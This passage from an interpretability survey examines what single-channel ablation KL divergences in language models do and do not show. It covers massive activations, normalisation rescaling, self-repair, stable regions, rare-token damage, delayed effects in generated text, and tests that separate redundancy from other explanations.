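| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |

Setting the values to their means left the perplexity of all seven models unchanged to two decimal places. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break under zero ablation. The rise in loss differs by a factor of more than 20 even between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Owen and colleagues classify the effects at the bottom of the table as harmless, which is reasonable for someone who wants to compress a model. But these effects are still large on the scale of single-channel KLs. Even Phi-4's 0.02 nats is about ten times the equal share of 0.002 in the invented model with 4,096 channels.

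*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce and use extreme values that hardly vary. One or two early feed-forward blocks write these values, usually at the first token. The residual stream carries them through the middle of the network until late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In between, each normalisation divides the token's vector by a huge number, which shrinks its ordinary channels to almost nothing and leaves nearly the same vector in every text. Attention heads can use this fixed vector as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. The extreme values thus work like model parameters stored in the residual stream.

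Li's intervention fits this account in Llama-3-8B, where the average share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. But in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the sinks remained after the same intervention, and the loss still rose by 4.5 and 5.8 nats, respectively. The disappearance of attention sinks therefore can't have caused the damage in those two models.

Language models in general do not need massive activations either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adding a second normalisation to the output of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Attention sinks remained almost as common. A large KL from zeroing a massive activation therefore shows that the trained network relies on it, but a network trained differently could do the same task without it. *Attention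 Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that massive activations also regulate gradients during training. If so, ablating a trained model would not reveal that function.

The layer at which the channel is ablated also matters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer. Zeroing the channel just before that layer removes an ordinary value, and the layer will probably write the massive one anyway. So ablating the same channel can produce a tiny KL divergence at one layer and a very large one at the next.

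### Before or after normalisation

A small example shows how normalisation changes the effect of a replacement. Take a stream with four channels and the vector $(100, 1, 1, 1)$. RMSNorm, without its scaling weights, divides each entry by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac14(100^2+1+1+1)}\approx 50.0$$

The result is about $(2.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02)$. If the experimenter zeroes the first entry before normalisation, the divisor falls to $\sqrt{3/4}\approx 0.87$. The table compares zeroing with two other interventions.

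| Intervention on the first channel | First channel after RMSNorm | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Change 100 to 90 before RMSNorm | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Set to zero before RMSNorm | 0 | 1.15 |
| Set to zero after RMSNorm | 0 | 0.02 |

Changing the large value by 10 percent barely changes the normalised vector, which helps to explain why Sun, Chen and colleagues could replace massive activations with their means. Zeroing the value before the normalisation makes the other three channels 58 times as large. Later layers then receive strong signals from channels that the model normally keeps near zero at this token. This is spoofing as defined earlier, because the new value adds a misleading signal as well as deleting whatever information the old one carried. Zeroing the value after the normalisation instead gives the next part of the layer a vector close to zero.

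Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, give the general formula for this rescaling. If a component makes up a share $s$ of the vector's squared length, removing it before RMSNorm multiplies everything else by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}$$

After the last layer, the factor applies to every remaining contribution to the logits. Suppose a channel makes up half of the squared length but has no direct effect on the logits. Removing it before the final normalisation multiplies all logits by 1.41. In the three-token example from the first section, the probabilities would change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The KL is 0.038 nats, even though the tokens keep the same order and the channel affected their scores only through the divisor. Zeroing the same channel after the normalisation gives a KL of exactly zero.

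When a study ablates a channel through its normalisation weights, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, a small KL shows that whatever reads the normalised vector can work without that channel's entry. It can't show that the model would be unaffected if the large value were absent from the stream.

In BERT, the normalised vector is itself the residual stream, so the same procedure also changes the divisor of the next normalisation. The ablations in *BERT Busters* therefore include some rescaling, which is another reason not to compare the size of their effects directly with results from models that normalise before each read.

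An experimenter can separate the two effects by zeroing the channel in the stream twice, once letting the later normalisations recompute their divisors and once holding the divisors at their values from the intact run. If the KL is large only in the first run, the channel affects the output mainly because its size changes the divisors. For channels of ordinary size, the two runs should agree closely.

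### Combinations that never occur in real text

Resample ablation uses only values that the channel really takes, but it can still produce unnatural combinations of values across channels, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two channels fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first value from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such unnatural points unless the natural region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

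No fixed replacement value is safe for every shape. Mean ablation stays inside this disc because it moves every point to the vertical line through the centre. It would fail if the natural values lay on a ring, because it would move points into the empty middle, which is as unnatural as the space outside the ring.

Li and Janson think that requiring natural vectors is both too strict and too lenient. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it nearly always produces a combination that never occurs naturally. This does no harm if later layers respond as before. But even a natural vector can be misleading, as in the two-input classifier, where the inserted value belonged to the other input. If a channel's value is equally predictable from the other channels, those channels also carry its information. Later layers may still be unable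 to use information that a separate predictor can recover, as with the probes in the first section.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural vector harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. They also build small networks in which an intervention does harm that the output doesn't reveal. In one, the intervention switches on a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs, and this unit alone produces the expected answer. Similarly, removing the channel could disable the normal computation while a route that the model never uses on real text happens to give the same prediction. The KL would be small, and Li and Janson's bound would still hold, because a constant does suffice. But it would be wrong to conclude that the channel plays no part in the normal computation.

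In an extension of this network, the intervention has no visible effect in some contexts and changes the answer in others. An additional input from the context normally produces a third answer only if it reaches at least 1, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. This change would not show up in tests with inputs below 0.75. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the internal state from its natural range and testing the intervention in varied contexts, though they concede that nobody can test every context.

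Training can make zero a neutral value. Dropout, a technique that sets random values to zero during training, trains a network to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation measures deletion more accurately. But as Li and Janson point out, it also trains the network to share its work among many parts, since any of them may be missing. A small KL in such a model could well reflect redundancy that a model trained without dropout may not have.

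For a single channel, the experimenter can try many replacement values. Li and Janson used gradient descent to find the best constants for whole attention heads, but replacing one channel with the same constant at every token means searching over only one number. The experimenter can plot $K(a)$ at a dozen values across the channel's natural range, including zero and the mean. If the curve is close to zero throughout, neither the channel's level nor its variation matters much on that corpus while the other channels are intact. If the curve has a narrow minimum at the mean and rises steeply on both sides, the output is sensitive to the channel, and mean ablation gives a small KL only because the channel's value rarely changes. A channel with extreme values at a few tokens needs a separate curve for those positions, since no single constant can match both the extreme and the ordinary values.

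## Can a channel matter although the measured KL is small?

A model can depend on a channel even if ablating it produces a small KL. Later layers react to the ablation and may offset most of the damage. The KL is also an average over tokens, so it may be small when the damage falls on very few of them. Finally, it measures only next-token effects, so it doesn't include damage that shows up only in text the model writes later.

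### Later layers can offset the damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the rest of a network responds when one layer is ablated. They used a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays. To measure the response, they separated two effects of an ablation on the logit of the most likely token.

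Suppose a layer adds the vector $c$ to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the logit of token $y$ is

$$\frac{w_y\cdot c}{\sigma}$$

where $w_y$ is the token's row of $W_U$, with the scaling weights folded in, and $\sigma$ is the divisor of the final normalisation. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in this term alone, with $\sigma$ and the outputs of all other layers held at their intact values. The total effect is the change in the logit when all later layers recompute their outputs. A single-channel KL measures a total effect.

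McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large if later layers also need what the ablated layer wrote. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the logit of the predicted token by much more than it had in the intact model. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout.

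A 70 percent repair reduces the KL by a larger fraction than it reduces the logit shifts. For small changes, the KL scales with the square of the logit shifts, so if the repair shrinks every shift to 30 percent of its original size, the KL falls to about 9 percent of its original value.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the total change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the repair exceeded the loss. The average logit can therefore stay almost unchanged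 while the logit rises on some tokens and falls on others. KL divergence would still reflect these changes, because their contributions to it can't cancel.

Part of the repair came from the normalisation's rescaling, since removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the divisor falls by 2 percent, the rescaling adds about 0.3 to that logit, enough to offset most of the loss in the example above. But it raises the other positive logits too, so it can restore the correct token's logit without restoring the probabilities or lowering the KL.

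Feed-forward neurons supplied another part of the repair. In the last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the strongest repairing neuron offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases tested, all of them tokens on which the head had an unusually large direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed with the text, and no neuron was among the ten strongest at more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Many of these neurons opposed the head's effect in the intact model and opposed it less after the ablation.

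These experiments removed the outputs of heads and layers. Ablating a channel at layer $l$ instead removes everything that earlier layers have written to one coordinate, while later layers can still write to it. The difference between the two runs at the last layer is

$$h'_{L,i}-h_{L,i}=(a-h_{l,i})+\sum_{k>l}\Delta w_{k,i}$$

where $a$ is the replacement value and $\Delta w_{k,i}$ is the change in what layer $k$ writes to channel $i$. If the sum cancels the first term, later layers have restored the value. If the sum is zero, they have written exactly what they would have written anyway, but the ablation may still matter little because those writes are large. A channel that holds 1 at layer $l$ and receives another 9 later loses only a tenth of its final value. This is dilution, which an experimenter could mistake for repair.

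### Later layers can ignore small changes

Removing a value may also do no harm because later layers produce almost the same output without it. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, proposed that small changes to a real activation should barely change the output, and called the region where this holds a plateau. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped such plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

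Janiak and colleagues took the last token's vector after the first layer and moved it in small steps towards the vector from another prompt. At each step they measured how far the final residual vector had moved. When the prompts had very different likely continuations, such as one ending in "was very" and one ending in "was in", the final vector barely changed at first, jumped partway along, and then barely changed again. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries between them. The boundaries were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

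Ablating an ordinary channel usually moves the vector too little to cross such a boundary. If all $d$ channels vary equally and independently, replacing one with its mean moves the vector by about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of the typical distance between two activations. That is 2.4 percent in the smallest Qwen2 model, which has 896 channels, and 1.1 percent in a model with 4,096. Janiak and colleagues moved their vectors in steps of about 2 percent, so ablating one channel moves the vector by roughly one step, and probably in a less sensitive direction. We would expect a small KL inside a stable region, even if the output depends strongly on which region the vector is in.

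How flat the plateau looks depends on the layer and the direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) disturbs the stream at layer 2 and measures the response near the end, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the two points. A channel may therefore have a lower KL at an early layer than at a late one simply because more layers follow, even if it carries the same amount of information at both. The paper also reports that models are more sensitive in some directions than in others.

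Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found related structure in newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measured how far a group of layers spread neighbouring points apart. Real activations lay in basins, where the layers spread points less than in the surrounding space. Barriers of high spreading separated the basins of different activations.

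One of Finlayson and colleagues' controls amounts to resample ablation of every channel at once. They shuffled each coordinate independently among real activations, which preserves every channel's average and spread but destroys the combinations. At first the layers changed these vectors differently from real ones, often shrinking them where they would have lengthened a real activation. After more layers the difference faded. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. Later layers can apparently make a disturbed vector resemble a real activation again, but they can't recover the original information, since a shuffled vector doesn't come from any one text.

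Moving an activation across the boundary of a basin can have a large effect. Finlayson and colleagues moved the activation at a single token in Llama 3 8B Instruct into a basin associated with refusals, and the model refused a harmless request.

### Is repair a form of redundancy?

If a channel's value varies from text to text and later layers restore it after ablation, the information must also have been present elsewhere, either in the token's other channels or in the streams of earlier tokens. It was therefore redundant at the layer of the ablation. Restoring a constant requires no information about the text, so it is not evidence of redundancy. For example, BERT's normalisation refills an ablated channel with a fixed shift. A plateau is a form of redundancy, as in the earlier threshold example, where a signal spread over 100 channels survives the loss of a few.

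Some repair involves no spare copy. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's net effect on the logit was already 0.3 before the ablation, and a small KL correctly reflects that.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal strength ($\lambda=1$) through zero to its opposite ($\lambda=-1$), and measured the contribution $E$ of individual later neurons and directions to the verdict:

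$$E(\lambda)=E_0+\gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the later part opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded measurably, and 52 of those were counterweights. A backup that switches on only after a loss should produce a bend instead of a straight line. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 percent of the response range.

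This is good evidence that counterweights are common in this task, but they chose the 81 directions because those directions strongly promote or suppress words related to truth. The search could have missed a backup with no such link to the vocabulary. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, probably because changing one or two neurons barely alters the length of the stream's vector.

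Other experiments point to backups as well as counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier tokens. As it removed these heads one after another, later heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so, as counterweights would, and a separate set of backup heads contributed more. When it removed the retrieved signal only from the inputs of selected later heads, the suppressing heads still responded but the backup heads did not. The backup heads therefore seem to need some other change in the network, unlike a simple direct counterweight.

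Backups can look unimportant when tested alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by the effect of ablating each one. In the intact model, a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The paper then removed the three heads that the backups stand in for and ranked heads by how much each one's effect had grown. This raised the figure to 94 percent. Backup channels could have small KLs for the same reason, and so could the channels they back up.

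*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token when whole layers were deleted or swapped. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic, while changes to the middle layers did the least harm. Lad and colleagues suggest that redundancy or self-repair explains the robustness, but their test can't distinguish between the two.

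### Damage at a few tokens

Suppose ablating one channel produces a KL of 5 nats at one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere, while ablating another produces 0.005 nats at every token. Both average 0.005 nats. Ablating the second channel typically changes a token's log-probability by about 0.1, but ablating the first can reduce the probability of a nearly certain prediction to 0.7 percent.

The average does set a limit on such damage. Because KL is never negative, the share of tokens at which it reaches $t$ nats can't exceed the average $K$ divided by $t$:

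$$\Pr(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ge t)\le \frac{K}{t}$$

If the KL averages 0.0001 nats over the test corpus, it can reach 5 nats on at most one token in 50,000. Ablating the channel could still damage the model's output on a rare word, a particular programming language or an unusual kind of request.

The corpus must also be large enough to contain the rare case. An experimenter needs about $3/f$ independent tokens for a 95 percent chance of seeing an event that occurs at a fraction $f$ of tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel used 10,000 predictions, which is enough for that chance if the event occurs at one token in 3,300. An event that occurs at one token in 100,000 would be absent from about nine in ten samples of that size.

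In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units (feature maps) from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two drops lower the average over all 365 classes by only 0.1 points.

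Other units showed the same pattern as the bed unit. Removing any single unit in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But for more than half of the units in the last of these layers, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

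Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. If an ablation changed 8 of the 200 answers in every class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would lose about 4 points by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain drops of 15 to 50 points, especially when the damaged classes match what the unit responds to. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's tokens, although these networks are old and classify images.

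One natural way to divide the results is by word frequency. Puccetti and colleagues removed the outlier channels 308 and 381 from BERT and had it fill in hidden words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Without the channels, BERT chose common words more often and rare words less often. The size of both channels' values also correlated with how often the encoded token occurred in the training data, much more strongly than for random channels. Macocco and colleagues found the opposite effect in most of their newer models, where the outlier channels pushed the output towards common words. Separate results for common and rare words would distinguish these effects, but an average KL would not.

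Removing BERT's outlier channels was very damaging on average, so the effect was visible in the average even though it was uneven. The same paper has an example from a vision transformer of an effect that is easier to miss. Removing two outlier channels lowered accuracy from 98.6 to 98.5 percent on a test with 10 image classes, but from 92.5 to 84.9 percent on one with 100. Someone who had run only the easier test would have called the network robust, and someone who tests BERT's two channels on a single language task can likewise misjudge either of them.

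Describing how the KL is distributed across tokens can avoid much of this problem. The table compares three invented channels with the same average KL.

| KL in nats | Every token affected equally | One token in ten affected | One token in a thousand affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Median | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.005 | 0.05 | 5 |

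Even the 99th percentile does not show the rare damage in the last column. A report should therefore include the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles, the maximum, and the share of the total KL that comes from the most affected 0.1 percent of tokens. The maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens in the corpus, so it means little without that number.

Averaging the KL separately for each category of token can show what the affected tokens have in common, which percentiles can't. Useful categories include word frequency, language, code or prose, punctuation, and position in the text. An experimenter who chooses a category after looking at the damage should check the result on a second sample of text.

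### Effects that appear in later tokens

A small next-token KL can also add up over a longer text. Suppose that the intact model writes $n$ tokens by sampling from its own predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the whole text is the sum of the expected next-token KLs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x_{1:n})\,\|\,Q(x_{1:n})\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

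An average KL of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 500 tokens. If the model always picks its most likely token, a single changed token can change all the text after it. Felicio's relation suggested that a KL of 0.002 nats changes the top choice at 0.6 to 2.5 percent of tokens. If those changes were independent, between 32 and 80 percent of 64-token continuations would differ in at least one token.

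These calculations assume that the experimenter overwrites the channel at every token. An experiment that overwrites it only at the last token and measures only the next prediction misses any effects that reach later tokens through attention.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Nelson Guda tested both immediate and later effects. The study describes the geometry of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and reports the main interventions on the ten that developers had tuned to follow instructions. It divides the residual stream into four parts:

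- P is the single direction in $W_U$ that belongs to the token the model predicts.
- D contains the directions, after removing P, along which the stream varies most between prompts. On questions with one-word answers, it had about four dimensions.
- S contains the next most variable directions, about ten on the same questions.
- F is the rest of the stream, with thousands of dimensions.

Guda describes this order as closeness to the prediction, which is an interpretation of the results. The method doesn't measure closeness directly, since D, S and F are all perpendicular to the predicted token's direction, and after the first step the method ranks directions by variance.

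In the first experiment, Guda changed one part of the stream once, about an eighth of the way through the network, and measured the KL for the next token. Guda shuffled the coordinates of F and flipped signs at random, and rotated the other parts at random, which changes a part's direction but keeps its length.

| Part changed | KL when scrambled (nats) | KL when halved (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.000 | 0.001 |
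| D | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| S | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| F | 2.846 | 0.047 |

These are averages over ten models that differed widely. The KL from scrambling F ranged from 1.0 to 7.2 nats. Scrambling P has no effect because P has only one dimension, so there is no other direction to rotate into.

The KL for D was small partly because most of the rotation had disappeared near the output. On the one-word questions, the remaining angle at the second-to-last layer was below 2 degrees in the seven models that use all their feed-forward weights for every token, and at most 4.7 degrees in the three that use only some of them.

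The angle alone doesn't prove active repair. If later layers write 30 times as much along the original direction as was there before, dilution shrinks a 90-degree error to about 2 degrees. Guda also excluded the last layer, where all deviations grew. In Mistral 7B, the angle for the rotated part was 0.6 degrees at the second-to-last layer and 39 degrees at the last.

The clearest evidence of delayed effects comes from halving F once, at the start of a 64-token continuation. The next-token KL for this change was 0.047 nats on the one-word questions. On a more varied set of prompts, 12 percent of continuations changed at the first token and 61 percent had changed by the end, so about half kept the same first token but differed later. Most of the changed texts remained coherent, so a reader looking only for errors could also have missed the effect.

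Guda then scrambled selected directions at every step of a continuation, about 70 percent of the way through the network, so that later layers would have less opportunity to repair the change. The prompts were 80 story openings, for which D had 12 dimensions and S had 16. A further test used the most variable directions within F. In the table, the first generated token is position zero, and the average position excludes unchanged continuations.

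| Directions scrambled | Changed at the first token | Average position of first change | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 64.0% | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 28.2% | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Most variable part of F | 23.1% | 6.52 | 6.5% |

In all ten models, disrupting S took longer to change the text than disrupting D did. After scrambling D, a model might comment on the story instead of continuing it, whereas after scrambling S it usually continued the story with different details. Guda concludes that D controls how a response begins and S influences how it continues.

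The timing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a disturbance that changes the top choice less often will also take longer to produce its first change. If each token had the same chance $p$ of changing as the first, the average position of the first change would be $(1-p)/p$, or 0.56 for D and 2.55 for S. The measured positions are about twice as late, probably because some prompts are harder to disturb than others, but the ratio between S and D is nearly the same, 4.5 in the calculation and 4.8 in the experiment. Much of the delay could therefore come from S having a weaker effect at every token. The change in the kind of response is better evidence that the two parts do different things.

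Guda's last experiments test the parts of F that change from token to token. Replacing F with its value from one token earlier changed every continuation by the second generated token in all ten models. The directions along which F varied most over time contribute little to differences between prompts, but scrambling them made 92 percent of the outputs incoherent, compared with 4 to 9 percent for the three interventions in the table above.

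An experimenter can measure a channel's delayed effects without generating new text by overwriting the channel at one token, keeping the text fixed, and recording the KL at each following token. If the KL were 0.0001 nats at each of the next 200 tokens, the total effect would be 0.02 nats, 200 times the KL measured by the usual last-token test.

Comparing generated texts is also useful, but it needs a control. Guda found that rounding errors alone could change a model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. An intervention meant to change nothing left every continuation intact only after Guda corrected for this. A different continuation therefore doesn't prove that a channel matters. To show that it does, ablating the channel must change the text more often, or more consistently, than random changes of the same size do.

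## Which tests can tell redundancy from the other explanations?

Ablating one channel at a time can't distinguish a backup channel from one that no later layer uses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a constructed example in which two units of a network have identical activations and derivatives, and ablating either one changes nothing. One unit is a backup and the other is irrelevant, but they behave differently only after the experimenter also removes the part that the backup replaces. A test for redundancy therefore has to change several channels at once.

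### Three ways to store information in ten channels

Suppose that removing ten channels together gives a KL divergence of 1 nat. The channels could hold ten independent signals, each shifting the logits in its own direction. They could hold one signal spread across them, with each channel supplying a tenth of the shift. Or they could hold ten full copies of the same signal, any one of which is enough for later layers.

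By the second-order formula, the KLs from removing independent signals add up, while the KL from removing part of a spread signal grows with the square of the share removed. If the channels carry copies of the same signal, removing them does not change the output until the last copy is removed.

| KL in nats | Ten independent signals | One spread signal | Ten full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 channel removed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
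| 2 channels removed | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 channels removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 channels removed | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 10 channels removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the ten single-channel KLs | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Joint-to-sum ratio | 1 | 10 | infinite |

The joint-to-sum ratio in the last row is

$$R=\frac{K_{\text{joint}}}{\sum_i K_i}$$

where $K_{\text{joint}}$ is the KL from ablating all the channels together and $K_i$ is the KL from ablating channel $i$ alone. A ratio near 1 counts against both a spread signal and spare copies. A high ratio rules out independent signals, but it doesn't show that anything is redundant, since the spread signal reaches 10 without a single spare copy. Real copies would also rarely give a KL of exactly zero. If ablating each copy did 0.01 nats of damage by misleading later layers, the copies would have a ratio of 10 as well.

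A spread signal can't raise the ratio indefinitely. In the quadratic approximation, the square root of the KL measures the size of the logit shift, and a combined shift can't be larger than the sizes of its parts added together:

$$\sqrt{K_{\text{joint}}}\le\sum_i\sqrt{K_i}$$

The spread signal reaches this limit exactly, since 1 = 10 × 0.1. If the joint change is small enough for the approximation to hold, a ratio well above 10 for ten equally important channels must have another cause, such as spare copies or a threshold. The joint loss from BERT's channels 308 and 381 is 2.23 nats, somewhat above their limit of 1.92, but the formula doesn't apply to a change that large.

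The shape of the curve separates the three cases better than the ratio does. After five removals, the independent signals have lost half a nat, the spread signal has lost a quarter of a nat, and the copies have lost nothing. It also helps to measure the same ablations on a scale linear in the logits, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. Each channel of the spread signal then accounts for a tenth of the total change, so that signal's ratio falls from 10 to 1, while the ratio for the copies stays infinite.

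Rotating the axes is less useful here, because it can rule out independent signals but can't tell a spread signal from spare copies. Suppose the experimenter removes the one direction along which all ten channels rise and fall together. This raises the loss by 1 nat for the spread signal, and by the same amount for exact copies, because they rise and fall together too. For independent signals that vary equally, it raises the loss by only 0.1 nats.

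Even the curve can mislead if it shows only an average. Suppose the ten channels hold five independent signals with two copies each, and removing both copies of a signal has an effect of 0.2 nats. Removing five channels at random then has an average effect of 0.22 nats, close to the 0.25 nats for a spread signal. But with copied signals, the effect depends on which five channels are removed. It is zero if each signal keeps one copy and 0.4 nats if two signals lose both. For a spread signal it is 0.25 nats every time, so the experimenter should plot the curve for each random order as well as the average.

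### Removing more and more units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured cumulative ablation curves for three kinds of image classifier: a small network that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They set a growing share of the units to zero in random order, recorded the accuracy at each step, and repeated this with ten orders. A unit was a neuron in the digit network and a whole feature map in the other two.

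Some of the networks were trained on images with shuffled labels. No pattern connects a shuffled label to its image, so a network can get it right only by memorising it. Before ablation, all the networks had a training accuracy of nearly 100 percent. Under ablation, those that had memorised labels lost accuracy much sooner, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always lead to an earlier loss. Adding random noise to all units at once gave a similar result, which suggests that the fragility doesn't depend on the units' own axes.

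Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network needs. A curve that stays flat at first rules out many independent signals of equal importance, but it can't distinguish spare copies from units that the network doesn't use. Plotting KL divergence would also be more informative than plotting accuracy.

Networks trained without shuffled labels also differed in robustness. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting point, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five whose accuracy fell least from training images to new ones withstood ablation better than the five whose accuracy fell most. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with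 test accuracy.

Their dropout experiment tests copying most directly. A memorising network could withstand dropout by copying each value it needs to a few other units. But training would favour only as many copies as the dropout rate requires, so copying should stop helping when an experimenter removes a larger share of units than dropout did. They trained digit-classification networks with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Training accuracy hardly fell until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels were much more fragile than those trained on true labels.

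Copies of a signal would produce such a curve. If a signal has three copies and the experimenter removes units at random, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 percent when a fifth of the units are gone, 12.5 percent at half and 51 percent at four fifths. The results fit this account, but nobody located any copies. Networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

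The same experiment on a language model would remove random groups of channels at one layer and record the KL. In the invented model with 4,096 channels and a total of 8 nats, removing a random tenth of the channels would produce a KL of about 0.8 nats if they held independent signals, about 0.08 if they held one spread signal, and almost zero if they held many copies of everything.

Normalisation complicates this comparison because it can make a spread signal look partly redundant. If a signal covers all channels equally, removing half of them before an RMSNorm makes the remaining entries grow by 41 percent. The signal then falls to 71 percent of its strength instead of 50, and the KL is about a third of what it would be with the divisor held fixed. The experimenter should therefore run the test both with the divisor recomputed and with it held fixed.

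### What a unit responds to, and what the network needed to learn

It might seem easier to identify important units by what they respond to. Morcos and colleagues tested this with an index of class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them.

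Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from ablation. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective feature maps tended to matter less. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. One reason may be the averaging described earlier, since Zhou and colleagues found units whose removal harmed only a few classes. Another may be that several units detect the same thing, so ablating one does little harm.

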